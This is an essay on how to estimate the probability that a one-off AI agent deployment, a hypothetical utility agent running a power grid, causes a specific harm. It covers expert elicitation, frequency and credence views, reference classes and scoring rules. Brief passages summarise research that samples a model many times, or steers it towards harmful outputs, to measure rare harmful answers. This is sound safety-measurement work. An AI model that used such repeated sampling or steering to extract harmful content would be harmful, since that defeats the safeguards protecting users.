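# Estimating the Chance of a Specific Harm from a One-Off AI Deployment Using Expert Probabilities

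## What is being estimated

A deployment risk estimate is a probability that one specified harm will result from using a particular AI system in a particular place for a set time. Developers, regulators and insurers want this estimate before the deployment begins, when it has no track record, and they usually ask specialists for it. Statisticians and philosophers disagree about whether the estimate measures something about the deployment or only the specialists' opinions.

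In a hypothetical example, a regional power utility lets an AI agent (a program that takes actions through software tools) operate its network for twelve months. The agent can open and close switches, reroute power and send out repair crews without asking for approval each time. The harm is that more than 10,000 customers lose power for more than 24 hours in an outage that would not have happened without the agent. Five experts put the probability of this harm at 0.2%, 0.5%, 1%, 2% and 10%.

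This deployment is one-off because nobody can rerun that year on that network under the same conditions. The utility wants to know the individual risk, meaning the probability of the harm in this case rather than its rate in a group of cases. It has five expert probabilities, and the highest is fifty times the lowest.

### The event

Some of that spread may exist only because the experts interpreted the question differently. Suppose the expert who answered 10% counted storm outages that the agent prolonged, while the expert who answered 0.2% assumed that a human operator would confirm every switching action. The two might still agree about everything that will happen in the control room. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) often has to ask experts for probabilities, and its *Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis in Scientific Assessments* makes a well-defined question a required step in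 every method it describes. A companion paper, *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis*, adds that the question must specify region, period and units, and should ask for a quantity that someone could in principle observe.

For the utility, the system is a particular version of the agent with particular permissions, and the question must be clear about whether it also covers updates the vendor ships during the year. The setting is this network, including its staff and weather, and the period starts at the handover. If the utility switches the agent off in month three, before any harm occurs, the year counts as one without the harm, which is different from twelve months of safe operation. The severity threshold, "more than 10,000 customers for more than 24 hours", is ambiguous. It could describe 10,000 households without power for a full day, or a rolling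 failure in which no household loses power for more than an hour. Here it means that a single event leaves the same 10,000 or more customers without power for more than 24 hours without interruption.

Causal attribution is harder. The condition "would not have happened without the agent" compares the actual year with a hypothetical one, so the question must name the alternative to the agent, such as the utility's own operators using their previous software. If a storm brings down lines and the agent sends crews out in a bad order, so that repairs take thirty hours when the operators would have needed twenty, the harm has occurred. It counts even if the agent prevents other outages and the utility has its best year on record. Because no one can observe the hypothetical year, EFSA's demand for an observable quantity can only be met indirectly, by agreeing beforehand whose finding will settle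 the question.

The safeguards are also part of what defines the deployment, such as operators on shift, a cap on the agent's switching rate and a tested return to manual control. An expert needs to know whether to assume that these safeguards stay in place all year or to allow for the chance that somebody turns one off.

### Per action and per year

Even a careful description of the harm leaves open what the probability refers to. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026) point out in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* that the Act defines risk as a combination of the probability of harm and its severity, without specifying which event the probability refers to. They compare this to a forecast of a 40% chance of rain, which could mean that rain fell at some point on 40% of similar days in the past, or that rain will fall for about 40% of tomorrow. In the second case, some rain is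 close to certain.

An AI system allows the same two readings. If the event is "this interaction causes harm", the probability is usually low. If it is "some interaction causes harm during the year", the probability is much higher, because it accumulates over users and over time. When each of *n* interactions causes harm independently with probability *ε*, the probability of at least one harm is

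1 − (1 − *ε*)^*n*.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) consider a model that answers a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output. The expected number of harmful outputs is one a day, but the chance of at least one on a given day is about 63%, because some days have several and others have none.

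If the utility's agent takes two million actions in its year, a one-in-a-million chance of causing the outage per action gives an 86% chance of the outage over the year. The expert who answered 1% therefore implied a chance of roughly one in 200 million per action, and the expert who answered 10% implied about one in 19 million. All of these per-action figures sound negligible, so a vendor could truthfully quote one and badly mislead a regulator who read it as the risk of the deployment. Gasiola and colleagues call this kind of selective reading "risk hacking" and recommend asking for estimates under more than one interpretation.

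The gap between the two readings also appears in experiments. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to five small, safety-trained open models. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it had one attempt at each, and at least one harmful answer to 74% of them after 10,000 attempts at each. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) warns for the same reason that a model can look safe in a small beta test and still give out dangerous information somewhere in billions of requests.

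### Frequency, credence and chance

With the event settled, "the probability is 1%" can still mean three different things.

The chance of harm can be a frequency, meaning the share of cases in some group in which the harm occurred. The Joint Committee on Structural Safety, which writes a model code for engineers, explains this reading in its *Annex D*. If *N* similar structures each fail at a rate *p* per year, there should be about *pTN* failures over *T* years. Two hundred utilities with a 1% yearly rate would have about ten outages in five years. This reading is a problem for a group of one. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) points out, a coin tossed once lands heads with a frequency of 0 or 1, whatever its bias. The frequency for the utility's one year will also be 0 or 1.

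The number can instead be a credence, a person's degree of belief. *On Individual Risk* (Dawid, 2018) gives the usual explanation, which is based on betting. An expert who says 2% would regard two cents as a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if the outage happens. A credence depends on the person and the information they have, so five experts can hold five different credences without any of them being mistaken. On a strict version of this view, there is no "unknown probability" that the experts could be wrong about.

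Most people who ask for "the real risk" probably mean a physical chance, a tendency in the set-up itself that doesn't depend on what anyone believes. The standard example is a radium atom, which has a probability of about 0.0004 of decaying within a year. Under a rule that the philosopher David Lewis named the Principal Principle, someone who learns that the chance of an event is 1%, and learns nothing else that bears on it, should have a credence of 1%. The rule doesn't help anyone find the chance, though, and Dawid sees little guidance on how to assess one except by using frequencies. Radium atoms are plentiful and alike, but it is much less clear whether an agent running a power network has a definite chance, between 0 and 1, of causing an outage.

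Structural engineers have long faced this ambiguity. They compute failure probabilities for bridges and dams, many of them unique. JCSS rules out the frequency interpretation for design work because the data are too scarce, and treats the numbers in its code as degrees of belief held by a large group of experts. Vrouwenvelder, Beck and colleagues (2025) report in *Interpretation of probability in structural safety* that engineers are still discussing how to interpret these probabilities after more than fifty years of using them. Engineers can therefore use a probability without agreeing on what it means. Unlike the utility, they also have a long history of accepted designs against which to adjust their calculations.

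An expert panel's answer of 2% is its estimate of the chance of an outage, but it can also be misread as the share of experts who expect one. Dawid recounts a survey in which several pedestrians in Berlin and New York made a similar mistake, taking "a 30% chance of rain" to mean that three meteorologists in ten expected rain.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

Risk analysts also divide uncertainty by its source. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from variation that would remain even with full knowledge of the process, such as which week the ice storm arrives or which transformer fails first. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, such as not knowing whether the agent misreads a certain pattern of alarms. In *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*, Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026) attribute aleatoric uncertainty to the structure and epistemic uncertainty to the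 observer.

Their worked example shows how the two interact. A structure's strength varies around a mean of 50 with a standard deviation of 10, and its load varies around a mean of 20 with a standard deviation of 4. The structure fails when load exceeds strength. If both are normally distributed, the failure probability is 0.27%, all of it aleatoric. But the engineer has only estimated those means. If the true mean strength is 45, the failure probability is about 1%; if it is 55, about 0.06%. Across this modest range of mean strengths, the failure probability varies by a factor of about seventeen, which an engineer who reports only 0.27% has hidden.

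The boundary between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is not entirely firm. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) argues that the division only makes sense within a chosen model. Its example is a coin toss, which counts as aleatoric until someone measures the coin's motion well enough to predict how it will land. In *Aleatory or epistemic?*, Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009) call uncertainty epistemic when the modeller sees a way to reduce it by gathering data or refining the model. This practical definition makes the label depend on the modeller.

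More testing does not always reduce uncertainty, as Young (2026) proves with a simple construction in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*. A hidden switch is either on or off. In one region, outcomes are fair coin flips whichever way the switch is set, while in a second region the switch fully determines the outcome. If all the data come from the first region, no amount of them reduces the uncertainty about the second, but a single observation from the second region removes it. When a small share of the data does come from the second region, *n* observations barely reduce the uncertainty until that share reaches about 1 in *n*.

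The same applies to the utility. If the agent has a fault that appears only when ice brings down several lines at once, a million hours of fair-weather operation will leave the experts as unsure about it as before, but one realistic simulation of an ice storm might settle the question.

### One deployment, all deployments, any deployment

The "risk" of an AI agent can mean the rate of harm across deployments, the chance of harm somewhere in the world, or the chance of harm from one particular deployment. An insurer with hundreds of similar policies can rely on the rate, while a national regulator may care most about whether the harm happens anywhere. The utility's board needs to know the chance of harm from its own deployment.

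The chance of at least one outage across many utilities depends on whether the outages are independent. Suppose 200 utilities run the same agent for a year, and an expert's credence in an outage is 1% for each of them. If outages would come from independent local accidents, the expert should expect about two, and the chance of at least one is about 87%. Now suppose the 1% is entirely epistemic, meaning the expert thinks there is a 1% chance that the agent has a fault that would black out every network it runs, and that otherwise it is harmless. The expected number of outages is still two and the chance for any one utility is still 1%, but the chance of at least one outage falls to 1%, which is also the chance of 200 outages at once.

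Risk over time also depends on whether each year's risk is independent. An independent 1% risk each year adds up to almost 10% over ten years, but if the 1% is the chance of a hidden fault that would show itself in the first year, ten years are hardly riskier than one. The formula for compounding risk over actions makes the same assumption of independence, and two million actions by one agent with one set of habits may be far from independent. If an expert gives only "1%", readers can't tell which of these cases the expert had in mind.

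Those two million actions also give reason to doubt that the deployment is unrepeatable. In one sense it repeats, because the agent makes the same kinds of decision every day and analysts can count its mistakes. For language models, they can even measure some rare failures with little computation. Angell and colleagues steer a model towards harmful outputs, sample from the altered version, and reweight each output by how likely the original model was to produce it. With 500 samples they can estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. They also find that harmless rewording of a request can shift its probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so a measurement on one request is a poor guide to a deployment.

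The experts were asked about an outcome for the whole year. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that a thousand tosses of a coin also make up a single trial of a thousand-toss experiment. The utility's year is a single trial in this sense, with one result, outage or no outage. A second year would not repeat the trial, because by then the operators will have learned to trust or distrust the agent, the vendor will have changed the model, and the network will have new equipment. Counts of small errors can be good evidence of how often the agent goes wrong, but they are much weaker evidence of how often an error grows into a day-long blackout, because that step may never have occurred.

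There are four main views of how to interpret the experts' numbers. On the frequency view, the risk of this deployment is the rate of harm in a class of comparable cases, provided someone can specify the class. Others treat the risk as an informed degree of belief, which can draw on everything known about this utility and this agent. Risk modellers prefer to break the outage into steps, estimate the probability of each and calculate the overall probability from them. Sceptics answer that the evidence is too limited to support any single number, and that it would be more honest to give a range or use a decision rule that needs no probability.

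They disagree on four points. The first is when a frequency observed in a group applies to a single member of it. The second is what happens to five credences when somebody pools them into one. The third is how accurate expert panels are on questions like this; there is some record of their accuracy, but people interpret it differently. The fourth is which decisions the estimate can support, from setting an insurance premium to meeting a legal duty to assess risk.

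## Risk as the frequency in a class of cases

On the frequency view, the 1% in "a 1% risk of an outage" is the frequency of outages in a group of deployments. A single deployment has a risk only because somebody has placed it in that group, and placing it in a different group would change its risk. There are good arguments for this view, although it may seem to dodge the board's question.

In *Philosophical Foundations of Probability*, the philosopher Hans Reichenbach treats a probability as a relation between a reference class, such as throws of a die, and an attribute class, such as throws that land on six. "The probability of a six is 1/6" omits the reference class, which is harmless as long as everyone knows what it is. For the utility, the reference class might be deployments of AI agents on power networks, and the attribute class deployments that cause a day-long outage. Reichenbach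 leaves it to observation whether a probability exists between any two given classes.

The mathematician Richard von Mises, in *On the Foundations of Probability and Statistics*, restricts probability theory to mass phenomena and repetitive events, such as games of chance or deaths in a large population. His basic object, the collective, is a long series of similar cases in which the share with a given attribute settles towards a fixed value. The series must also be random, a condition that the philosopher C. D. Broad (1937) discusses in a review of the theory. Picking cases by their place in the series, such as every third case or each case that follows a failure, must not change the share. A vendor's successive releases fail this test if they get steadily safer, because the later ones cause harm less often than the series as a whole. Forty-year-old men as a group can have a probability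 of death in this sense, but von Mises thought the phrase had no meaning for any one of them, however much a doctor knew about his health.

Much of the argument for such a strict view is that people can check a rate in a class by counting cases. If an expert gives a single event a probability of 5/6 and it happens, that doesn't prove the expert right, because the event not happening wouldn't have proved the expert wrong. Counting also explains why probabilities add up as they do, whereas someone who treats probability as belief needs a separate argument that beliefs should obey the same arithmetic. Reichenbach adds that optimists and pessimists differ in how strongly they expect things, and that people use probabilities to correct those expectations rather than to report them.

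Reichenbach still has a use for statements about single cases. Someone who predicts "not a six" on every throw will be right about five times in six while knowing nothing special about the next throw. Reichenbach calls such a prediction a posit, a statement that a person treats as true as a gambler does when betting, and the frequency gives the posit its weight. The probability of the single case is then a "fictitious property", taken from the class because acting on it works well over many cases. A regulator or insurer can reasonably accept this fiction because it makes hundreds of such bets, whereas the utility's board is making only one.

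Few philosophers now accept frequentism as an account of what probability means, although statisticians still use it (Hubert, 2020). In *Reviving Frequentism*, Hubert proposes a version based on physics, which defines a probability as the long-run frequency that almost all possible starting conditions would produce. This definition does not cover everything people ordinarily say about probability, and Hubert leaves the rest to other interpretations. The chance of harm in one unrepeatable year at one utility probably needs one of those other interpretations.

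### John Smith and the utility

The Victorian logician John Venn supported the frequency view but also raised the best-known objection to it. He asked how anyone would find the right statistics for John Smith, a thirty-year-old man who lives in India and has cancer. In Venn's invented figures, 98 in 100 men of thirty live another year, as do 90 in 100 residents of India and 20 in 100 men with cancer. All three figures can be correct, and they conflict only when someone wants a single number for Smith's chance of living another year.

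Venn thought the difficulty was mild when one class lies inside another, because the narrower class usually resembles the individual more closely. It is worse when the classes only partly overlap. Suppose a stay in Madeira harms nine in ten English people and helps nine in ten consumptives (people with tuberculosis). A consumptive Englishman cannot tell from these figures whether to go, because English consumptives might almost all recover there or almost all die. Most people would give more weight to his tuberculosis than to his nationality, but Venn noted that they would be relying on medical knowledge that the two statistics do not contain.

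Philosophers call this the reference class problem, and the utility's agent has it too. The agent is a software roll-out, an AI agent, a change to grid control and one of its developer's releases. Suppose the records for those classes look like this (all the figures are invented):

| Class | Cases | Bad outcomes | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large software roll-outs | 4,000 | 12 | 0.3% |
| Changes to grid-control systems | 500 | 4 | 0.8% |
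| AI agents running physical equipment | 60 | 3 | 5% |
| This developer's earlier releases | 9 | 0 | 0% |

The utility's experts gave answers from 0.2% to 10%, and some of that range could come from their choosing different classes of cases. An engineer who has seen dozens of roll-outs might start near 0.3%, and an AI researcher near 5%, even if they agree on every figure in the table and on what the question means.

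The attribute class also has a problem. Most AI agents that run physical equipment are in places like warehouses, where they couldn't black out a town. A "bad outcome" in that row therefore has to mean something like serious physical damage. Someone then has to judge how often such a fault would become a day-long outage on a power network, so the 5% already depends a good deal on opinion.

An insurer can tolerate the ambiguity for a while. Venn imagined an office that insures travellers to Madeira and could charge a consumptive Englishman either the English rate or the consumptive rate. Either choice would balance its accounts in the long run, as long as the mix of customers stayed the same. But once customers saw the rates, every English consumptive would sign up as a consumptive to pay less. The English class would lose its best risks, and the office would have to adjust both rates. The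 utility's vendor has a similar incentive to describe the agent as a software roll-out, with a rate of 0.3%, rather than as an AI agent, with a rate of 5%. If enough vendors do this, the rate for software roll-outs will rise.

### Narrowing the class

Reichenbach's *The Theory of Probability* (1949) gives the standard advice to use the narrowest class that has reliable statistics. Venn had reached much the same rule by starting with everything known about the individual and dropping one attribute after another until the gain in cases no longer made up for the loss of resemblance.

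This advice is sensible for life insurance, where there are millions of lives and a few attributes matter a great deal. For the utility, narrowing the class soon leaves too few cases. Of the 500 changes to grid control, perhaps 200 involved new software. At a true rate of 1%, an analyst would expect two outages among those 200, but none or four would not be unusual, so the observed rate could easily be zero or double the true one. Perhaps six of the 200 involved an AI system of any kind, and one of those six could act without an operator's approval. Once the class also has to match this network's ice storms, it contains only the deployment in question, and no frequency can be observed until the year is over.

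The rule doesn't specify how far to narrow the class, because "reliable" has no fixed meaning. It also doesn't determine which class to use when classes overlap. If the two narrowest classes with usable records are software changes to grid control and AI agents in the energy industry, neither contains the other, and the utility has the same problem as in the example of the consumptive Englishman.

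A narrower class isn't always better, either. Restricting the records to utilities whose names begin with a vowel would discard cases without making the remaining ones more relevant. Restricting them to networks that suffer ice storms seems worthwhile, but only because engineers know what ice does to power lines. Someone has to decide which attributes matter before anyone can count cases, and with few cases, the counts can do little to correct a bad decision. I expect most of the disagreement among the utility's experts to be about which attributes matter.

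### Valid models, different risks

The problem persists in medicine, which has far more data than the utility. Stern (2010), in *The Discordance of Individual Risk Estimates and the Reference Class Problem*, collects cases in which sound statistical models give the same patient very different risks. In the clearest case, Lemeshow and colleagues applied two models of death in intensive care to 11,320 patients. The models were about equally well calibrated and about equally good at separating patients who died from those who lived. On average their predictions differed by only one percentage point, but for individual patients they differed by 10 to 20 points in 19.1% of cases and by more than 20 points in another 19.8%.

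The models disagreed because they sorted patients by different attributes. One used 12 risk factors and the other 13, and only three appeared in both: coma, creatinine (a measure of kidney function) and blood oxygen. Putting all 22 factors into one model, much as Venn wanted separate figures for consumptive Englishmen, would not necessarily settle a patient's risk. Even if each factor were a simple yes or no, there would be more than four million combinations, and most of the 11,320 patients would have a combination no one else had. A combined model therefore has to assume something about how the factors interact, and different assumptions can again give one patient different risks.

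Stern also gives a small example in which three of six patients will suffer some event. A method divides the six into a high-risk group of three, two of whom have the event, and a low-risk group of three, one of whom does. Nine methods can do this, because there are three ways to choose the two patients with the event for the high-risk group and three ways to choose the one without. All nine are equally accurate by the usual measures, yet no patient has the same risk under all of them. Each patient who has the event is in the high-risk group under six methods and the low-risk group under three, while each of the other patients is in the high-risk group under three and the low-risk group under six.

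Stern concludes that a patient has no single true risk, and quotes von Mises, who called the idea of one "total nonsense". The evidence doesn't quite establish that, because two models could give different estimates for a patient who does have a true risk if both leave out relevant information. The intensive-care study does show that models can perform well across a population while their estimates for individual patients contain large errors, or at least differ widely. Lemeshow and colleagues therefore accepted the models for comparing hospitals and designing trials, but advised against using them to decide an individual patient's care.

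### Letting the data settle a disagreement

Two conflicting models can be used to correct each other if there are enough cases. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, 2023) proves that people who accept the same data and are willing to revise their models cannot keep disagreeing about a large share of individual probabilities. The method uses the cases on which the models disagree as a reference class.

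Imagine an insurer with records of 20,000 agent deployments and two models, A and B, that predict outages. The procedure runs as follows:

1. The insurer picks out the deployments on which the models differ by more than a chosen margin, *ε*. With a margin of two percentage points, suppose there are 3,000.
2. It splits them by which model gives the higher number. Suppose B is higher on 2,000 of them, where A's predictions average 1% and B's average 5%.
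3. It counts the outages in that group. A's predictions imply 20 and B's imply 100, and no count can be close to both. If there were 90, A was badly wrong about the group. If there were 60, both models were.
4. It corrects the model that failed. With 90 outages the true rate was 4.5%, so the insurer adds 3.5 points to A's prediction for each of the 2,000 deployments.
5. It compares the corrected A with B and starts again.

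Each correction reduces the corrected model's average squared error, where the error is the gap between its prediction and the outcome (1 for an outage, 0 for none). If the models disagree on a share *α* of all cases, at least one available correction reduces the average squared error by *αε*²/8 or more. Since this average can't fall below zero, the corrections must eventually stop, and they stop only when the models nearly agree on nearly every case.

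The amount of data the insurer needs doesn't depend on how finely the models describe each case. Roth and colleagues point out that a description could include the position of every molecule in a person's body. Under Reichenbach's rule, that much detail would leave every class with one member. Here the insurer needs many cases on which the models disagree, but those cases need not be alike in any other way.

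The models are guaranteed only to agree, and they may agree on something false. Suppose it rains on half of all days. Perhaps every day has a 50% chance of rain, or perhaps the rainy days were fixed from the beginning of time, so that each day's chance was always 0 or 1. We can't tell which is true from records of rain alone. Two forecasters who both say 50% every day have no disagreement to reconcile, and they would have to change their forecasts only if a third forecaster did better.

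Two of the three authors have since distinguished the individual reference class problem from the problem at scale. The individual problem concerns one prediction, such as Alice's chance of dying this year. The problem at scale is whether two models can fit the same evidence and still disagree about a large number of people. Reconciliation deals with the problem at scale, but it doesn't determine which class should fix Alice's probability.

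It also takes a lot of cases. Leaving out constant factors, the number required grows as

√*E* · ln(1/*δ*) / *ε*^3.5,

where *E* is the models' initial squared error and *δ* is the accepted chance that the procedure fails. With an initial error of 0.1 and a 5% chance of failure, about 34,000 cases are enough to bring two models within five points of each other on 95% of cases. A large hospital system could manage that. But a margin of five points is useless for rare harms, since it treats 0.2% and 2% as the same answer. Reducing the margin to half a point raises the figure to about 34 million, even with an initial error of only 0.01. This is a guarantee for the worst case, and an insurer might need far fewer, but there are nowhere near that many power networks.

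The utility will have only one case. A year without an outage would do little to show which expert was right, since the one who said 0.2% gave that result a probability of 99.8% and the one who said 10% gave it 90%. An outage would favour the 10% expert by fifty to one, but only after the board had decided and customers had lost power. Waiting for other utilities to deploy the same agent may not help much either, since a shared fault would make their results count as little more than one case. The agent's two million actions provide a large sample for reconciling models of how often it makes a switching error, but not models of how often an error becomes an outage.

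Roth and colleagues consider a person in this position, whom they call Kasey. After reconciliation the two models agree about 99% of people, and Kasey is in the other 1%. They suggest that because such people are rare, an institution can take more trouble over each of them, for example by sending the case to a panel of experts. It could also give Kasey the benefit of the doubt and use the more favourable prediction. With a one-off deployment, the predictions disagree from the start, and the utility has already asked its panel. The benefit of the doubt is harder to apply there, because the prediction that favours the vendor exposes the customers to harm.

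### A problem for every interpretation

The philosopher Alan Hájek argued in a 2007 paper, *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too*, that people who treat probability as belief face the reference class problem as well as those who hold the frequency view. He went through the main interpretations of probability and found a version of the problem in each one that gives any real guidance.

On the classical interpretation, a probability is the share of equally possible cases in which the event happens, so it depends on how one divides up the possibilities. On the logical interpretation, it measures how strongly a body of evidence supports a claim, so it changes with the evidence and with the language used to describe that evidence. If probability is instead a physical tendency, one has to specify which set-up has it. For example, "this agent on this network" and "this agent on this network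 during an ice storm" are different set-ups, and the same hour in January can be an instance of both.

On the most permissive view of credences, any set of them is acceptable if it obeys the rules of probability, so an expert needs no reference class. Hájek objects that this view gives nobody a reason to be guided by the number. Most people who defend credences also expect them to reflect known frequencies, so the expert has to decide which frequencies to use. Roth and colleagues likewise note that Bayesians, who revise their credences as evidence arrives, face the reference class problem when they choose a prior (the credence they start from).

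Hájek distinguishes the metaphysical problem of what an event's probability *is*, if it changes with the class, from the epistemological problem of which probability a person should act on. He thinks the metaphysical problem disappears once people accept that every probability is conditional. The outage has one probability given that the agent is a software roll-out and another given that it is an AI agent. The two are compatible, just as a town can be at different distances from two cities. Stern similarly recommends that doctors speak of the probability of a heart attack given a particular list of risk factors. Hájek concedes that the epistemological problem remains, and it is the one that matters to the utility's board, which has to decide whether to approve the agent.

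The argument therefore removes one reason for preferring credences to frequencies, but it doesn't make the frequency view any more useful for a single deployment. Credences still have a practical advantage, because an expert can draw on several classes at once instead of choosing one. As a crude illustration, an expert might give a weight of 50% to the rate for software roll-outs, 40% to the rate for grid-control changes and 10% to the rate for AI agents. The weighted average is about 1%. Another expert, who thinks the agent's autonomy matters most, might give AI agents 50% and the other two classes 25% each, and get about 2.8%. The counts in the table they both used give no reason to prefer either set of weights, so the experts would have to defend their numbers by discussing this agent and this network.

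## Risk as informed credence

On the personalist view, an event's probability is the credence on which an informed person would act, so the judgement that leads one expert to 1% and another to 2.8% is the probability itself. A unique event therefore needs no reference class, and the utility's board can ask for a probability even if nothing like its deployment has happened before.

Frank Ramsey in Cambridge and Bruno de Finetti in Italy developed this view independently in the 1920s. Ramsey's essay "Truth and Probability" (1926) measures a belief by how far someone is prepared to act on it, for instance by betting. Suppes (2006), in *Ramsey's Psychological Theory of Belief*, notes that Ramsey still accepted the frequency theory for physics. In a later note, *Probability and Partial Belief*, Ramsey gave up the psychological reading and treated subjective probability as a consistency condition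 on the theory that people maximise expected utility, the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage proved that anyone whose choices meet certain conditions, such as never preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, chooses as if maximising expected utility under some set of probabilities.

Suppose the agent would save the utility $1 million over the year, and the outage would cost it $50 million. If the board cares only about expected cost, it acts as though the outage has a probability of 2% or less when it approves the agent, and 2% or more when it rejects it. This is true even if the board refuses to name a number.

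De Finetti (1933), in *On the Probability Concept*, starts with the budget for a planned factory. The planner uses whatever costs and sales seem plausible for this factory, even if they differ from those of every existing one. De Finetti also argues against defining a probability as the limit of a frequency in an endless series of cases. If infant mortality in a country keeps falling towards zero, that limit is zero, but an insurer who priced this year's policies on that basis would lose a great deal of money. People only ever deal with a finite number of cases, and changing any finite number of them doesn't affect the limit.

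Uncertainty can also concern facts that are already fixed. In a 1974 preface, excerpted in Bayesian Spectacles' *Probability Does Not Exist (Part III)*, de Finetti extends the idea to forgotten events and to calculations that nobody has bothered to do. An expert can therefore have a credence about whether the agent contains a particular fault, even though the software already determines the answer.

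### Coherence

Personalists require credences to be coherent, which means that no opponent could guarantee a profit by betting against them. De Finetti's example is a contest that someone can win, draw or lose. A bookmaker sets prices of 40, 20 and 30 lire for tickets that pay 100 lire on a win, a draw and a loss respectively, and will buy or sell at those prices. An opponent can buy all three for 90 lire and collect 100 whatever the result. If the prices were 50, 20 and 40, the opponent could sell all three for 110 lire and pay out 100. The bookmaker avoids a certain loss only if the prices add up to 100.

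By the same reasoning, the probability of an event must equal the sum of the probabilities of the separate ways it can happen. An expert who gives the outage a 1% chance for the year, but gives 0.8% to a first outage in winter and 0.7% to a first outage in the other months, has made the bookmaker's mistake, because the two parts add up to 1.5%.

Coherence does not determine which probability to choose. De Finetti compares it to logic, which can establish that if Socrates is a tree and trees are snakes, then Socrates is a snake, but not whether Socrates is a tree. All five of the utility's experts can be coherent, and a sixth could coherently say 70%. Devanesan (2023), in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, points out that a person could coherently give a probability of 0.99 to the sun exploding tomorrow. This is the main objection to the personalist view,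 and it is correct, though limited. A credence is worth acting on only if it is based on evidence.

### Rewarding honest numbers

Before anyone can examine that evidence, the expert has to state what they actually believe. An expert whose credence is 2% might say 0.2% to please the vendor, or 10% to avoid blame later. A proper scoring rule is a penalty that forecasters expect to be smallest when they state their true credence. The best-known one, the Brier score, is the square of the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. For an expert whose credence is 2%, it works out as follows:

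| Stated probability | Penalty if outage | Penalty if no outage | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0000 | 0.0000 | 0.0200 |
| 2% | 0.9604 | 0.0004 | 0.0196 |
| 10% | 0.8100 | 0.0100 | 0.0260 |

When the penalty is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the harm occurs, 0 if it doesn't), an expert with credence *p* who states *q* expects a penalty of *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)², which is smallest when *q* = *p*. If the gap were not squared, an expert with a credence of 2% would expect a penalty of 0.039 for saying 2% but only 0.020 for saying 0%, and so would do best to deny the risk.

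For rare harms, the Brier score gives only a weak incentive to report honestly. An expert who believes 2% but says 0% raises their expected penalty by just 0.0004. A logarithmic rule is stricter. Its penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability the expert gave to the actual outcome, so an expert who said 0% receives an infinite penalty if the outage occurs. But under either rule, an expert who believes 70% for no good reason still expects to do best by saying 70%. Scoring rules encourage honesty, but they reward knowledge only over many forecasts.

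### Learning from frequencies

De Finetti's most important result shows how evidence from other cases can inform a credence. Dawid explains it with a coin of unknown bias. A person with no reason to favour heads gives it a probability of about 0.5, but after seeing 75 heads in 100 tosses would give heads a probability closer to 0.75 on the next toss. Someone who treated the tosses as independent could not learn from them, because under independence the first hundred results do not change the probability of heads on the next toss.

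What the person may accept instead is that the order of results doesn't matter. Any sequence of four heads and three tails is then as probable as any other. De Finetti called such cases exchangeable, and proved that if a series of yes-or-no cases could be extended without end, a person who judges them exchangeable must have credences of the form

P(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ) = ∫₀¹ *θ*^*k* (1 − *θ*)^(*n* − *k*) d*F*(*θ*).

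The left side is the person's credence in one particular sequence of *n* results, of which *k* are "yes". On the right, *θ* is a possible long-run frequency of "yes", and *F* describes how the person's credence is spread over the possible values of *θ*. In words, the person must reason as if there were a fixed but unknown frequency and the cases were independent once that frequency was known, and must average over their uncertainty about the frequency.

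For example, Dawid describes an urn that starts with one red ball and one green. After each draw, the ball goes back in with another of the same colour. The sequence red, red, green has a probability of 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4, or 1/12, and green, red, red has a probability of 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4, which is also 1/12. The formula gives the same result if *F* spreads credence evenly over all frequencies from 0 to 1. After 75 reds in 100 draws, the urn contains 76 red balls out of 102, so the probability of red on the next draw is 74.5%.

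The theorem makes credences much less arbitrary. A person who judges cases exchangeable must base their credence about the next case partly on the observed frequency, unless they were certain of the long-run frequency from the start. Two people who start with different opinions will have similar credences after enough cases, provided neither rules out any frequency at the start.

Exchangeability is also a weaker requirement than the frequency view's, because the cases don't have to be alike in every relevant way. In Dawid's example, a teacher who knows that some students are brilliant and others are not, but doesn't know which, can treat their exam results as exchangeable. The teacher can no longer do this after learning that one student, Karl, is particularly bright. The utility's experts are more like the informed teacher, since they know a good deal about this network and this agent, and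 the theorem doesn't specify which other deployments they should treat as exchangeable with this one.

### Why individual risk stays elusive

Dawid calls accounts that start from frequencies and work towards a single case "group to individual", and finds that they all run into the reference class problem. Suppose a teacher wants to know Karl's risk of failing Statistics, and regards both the students and the exams as exchangeable. The teacher could use Karl's failure rate across other exams, or the failure rate of other students in Statistics. If Karl could resit Statistics indefinitely, the teacher could also use his failure rate over the resits. Each rate would be a sensible credence for someone who knew nothing else, but the rates will usually differ.

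Suppose each resit Karl passes makes him more confident and each one he fails makes him less confident, much as each draw changes the urn. His results are still exchangeable and will still settle towards some frequency, but that frequency isn't fixed in advance and depends partly on early luck. Dawid sees little reason to treat it as Karl's risk on the first attempt. Similarly, a few quiet months in the control room might lead the operators to watch the agent less closely.

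So Dawid tries the opposite direction, "individual to group". A forecaster gives a probability for every case, by any method, and other people compare the forecasts with what happens. The forecasts should at least be calibrated, meaning that stated probabilities match observed frequencies over many cases. If it rains every other day, a forecaster who always says 50% is calibrated, but so is one who says 0% or 100% each day and is always right. Checking only the odd days, which are all wet, separates them because the first forecaster still says 50%. Dawid allows checks on any set of days that someone could pick in advance using the forecaster's own information, such as Tuesdays that follow two wet days.

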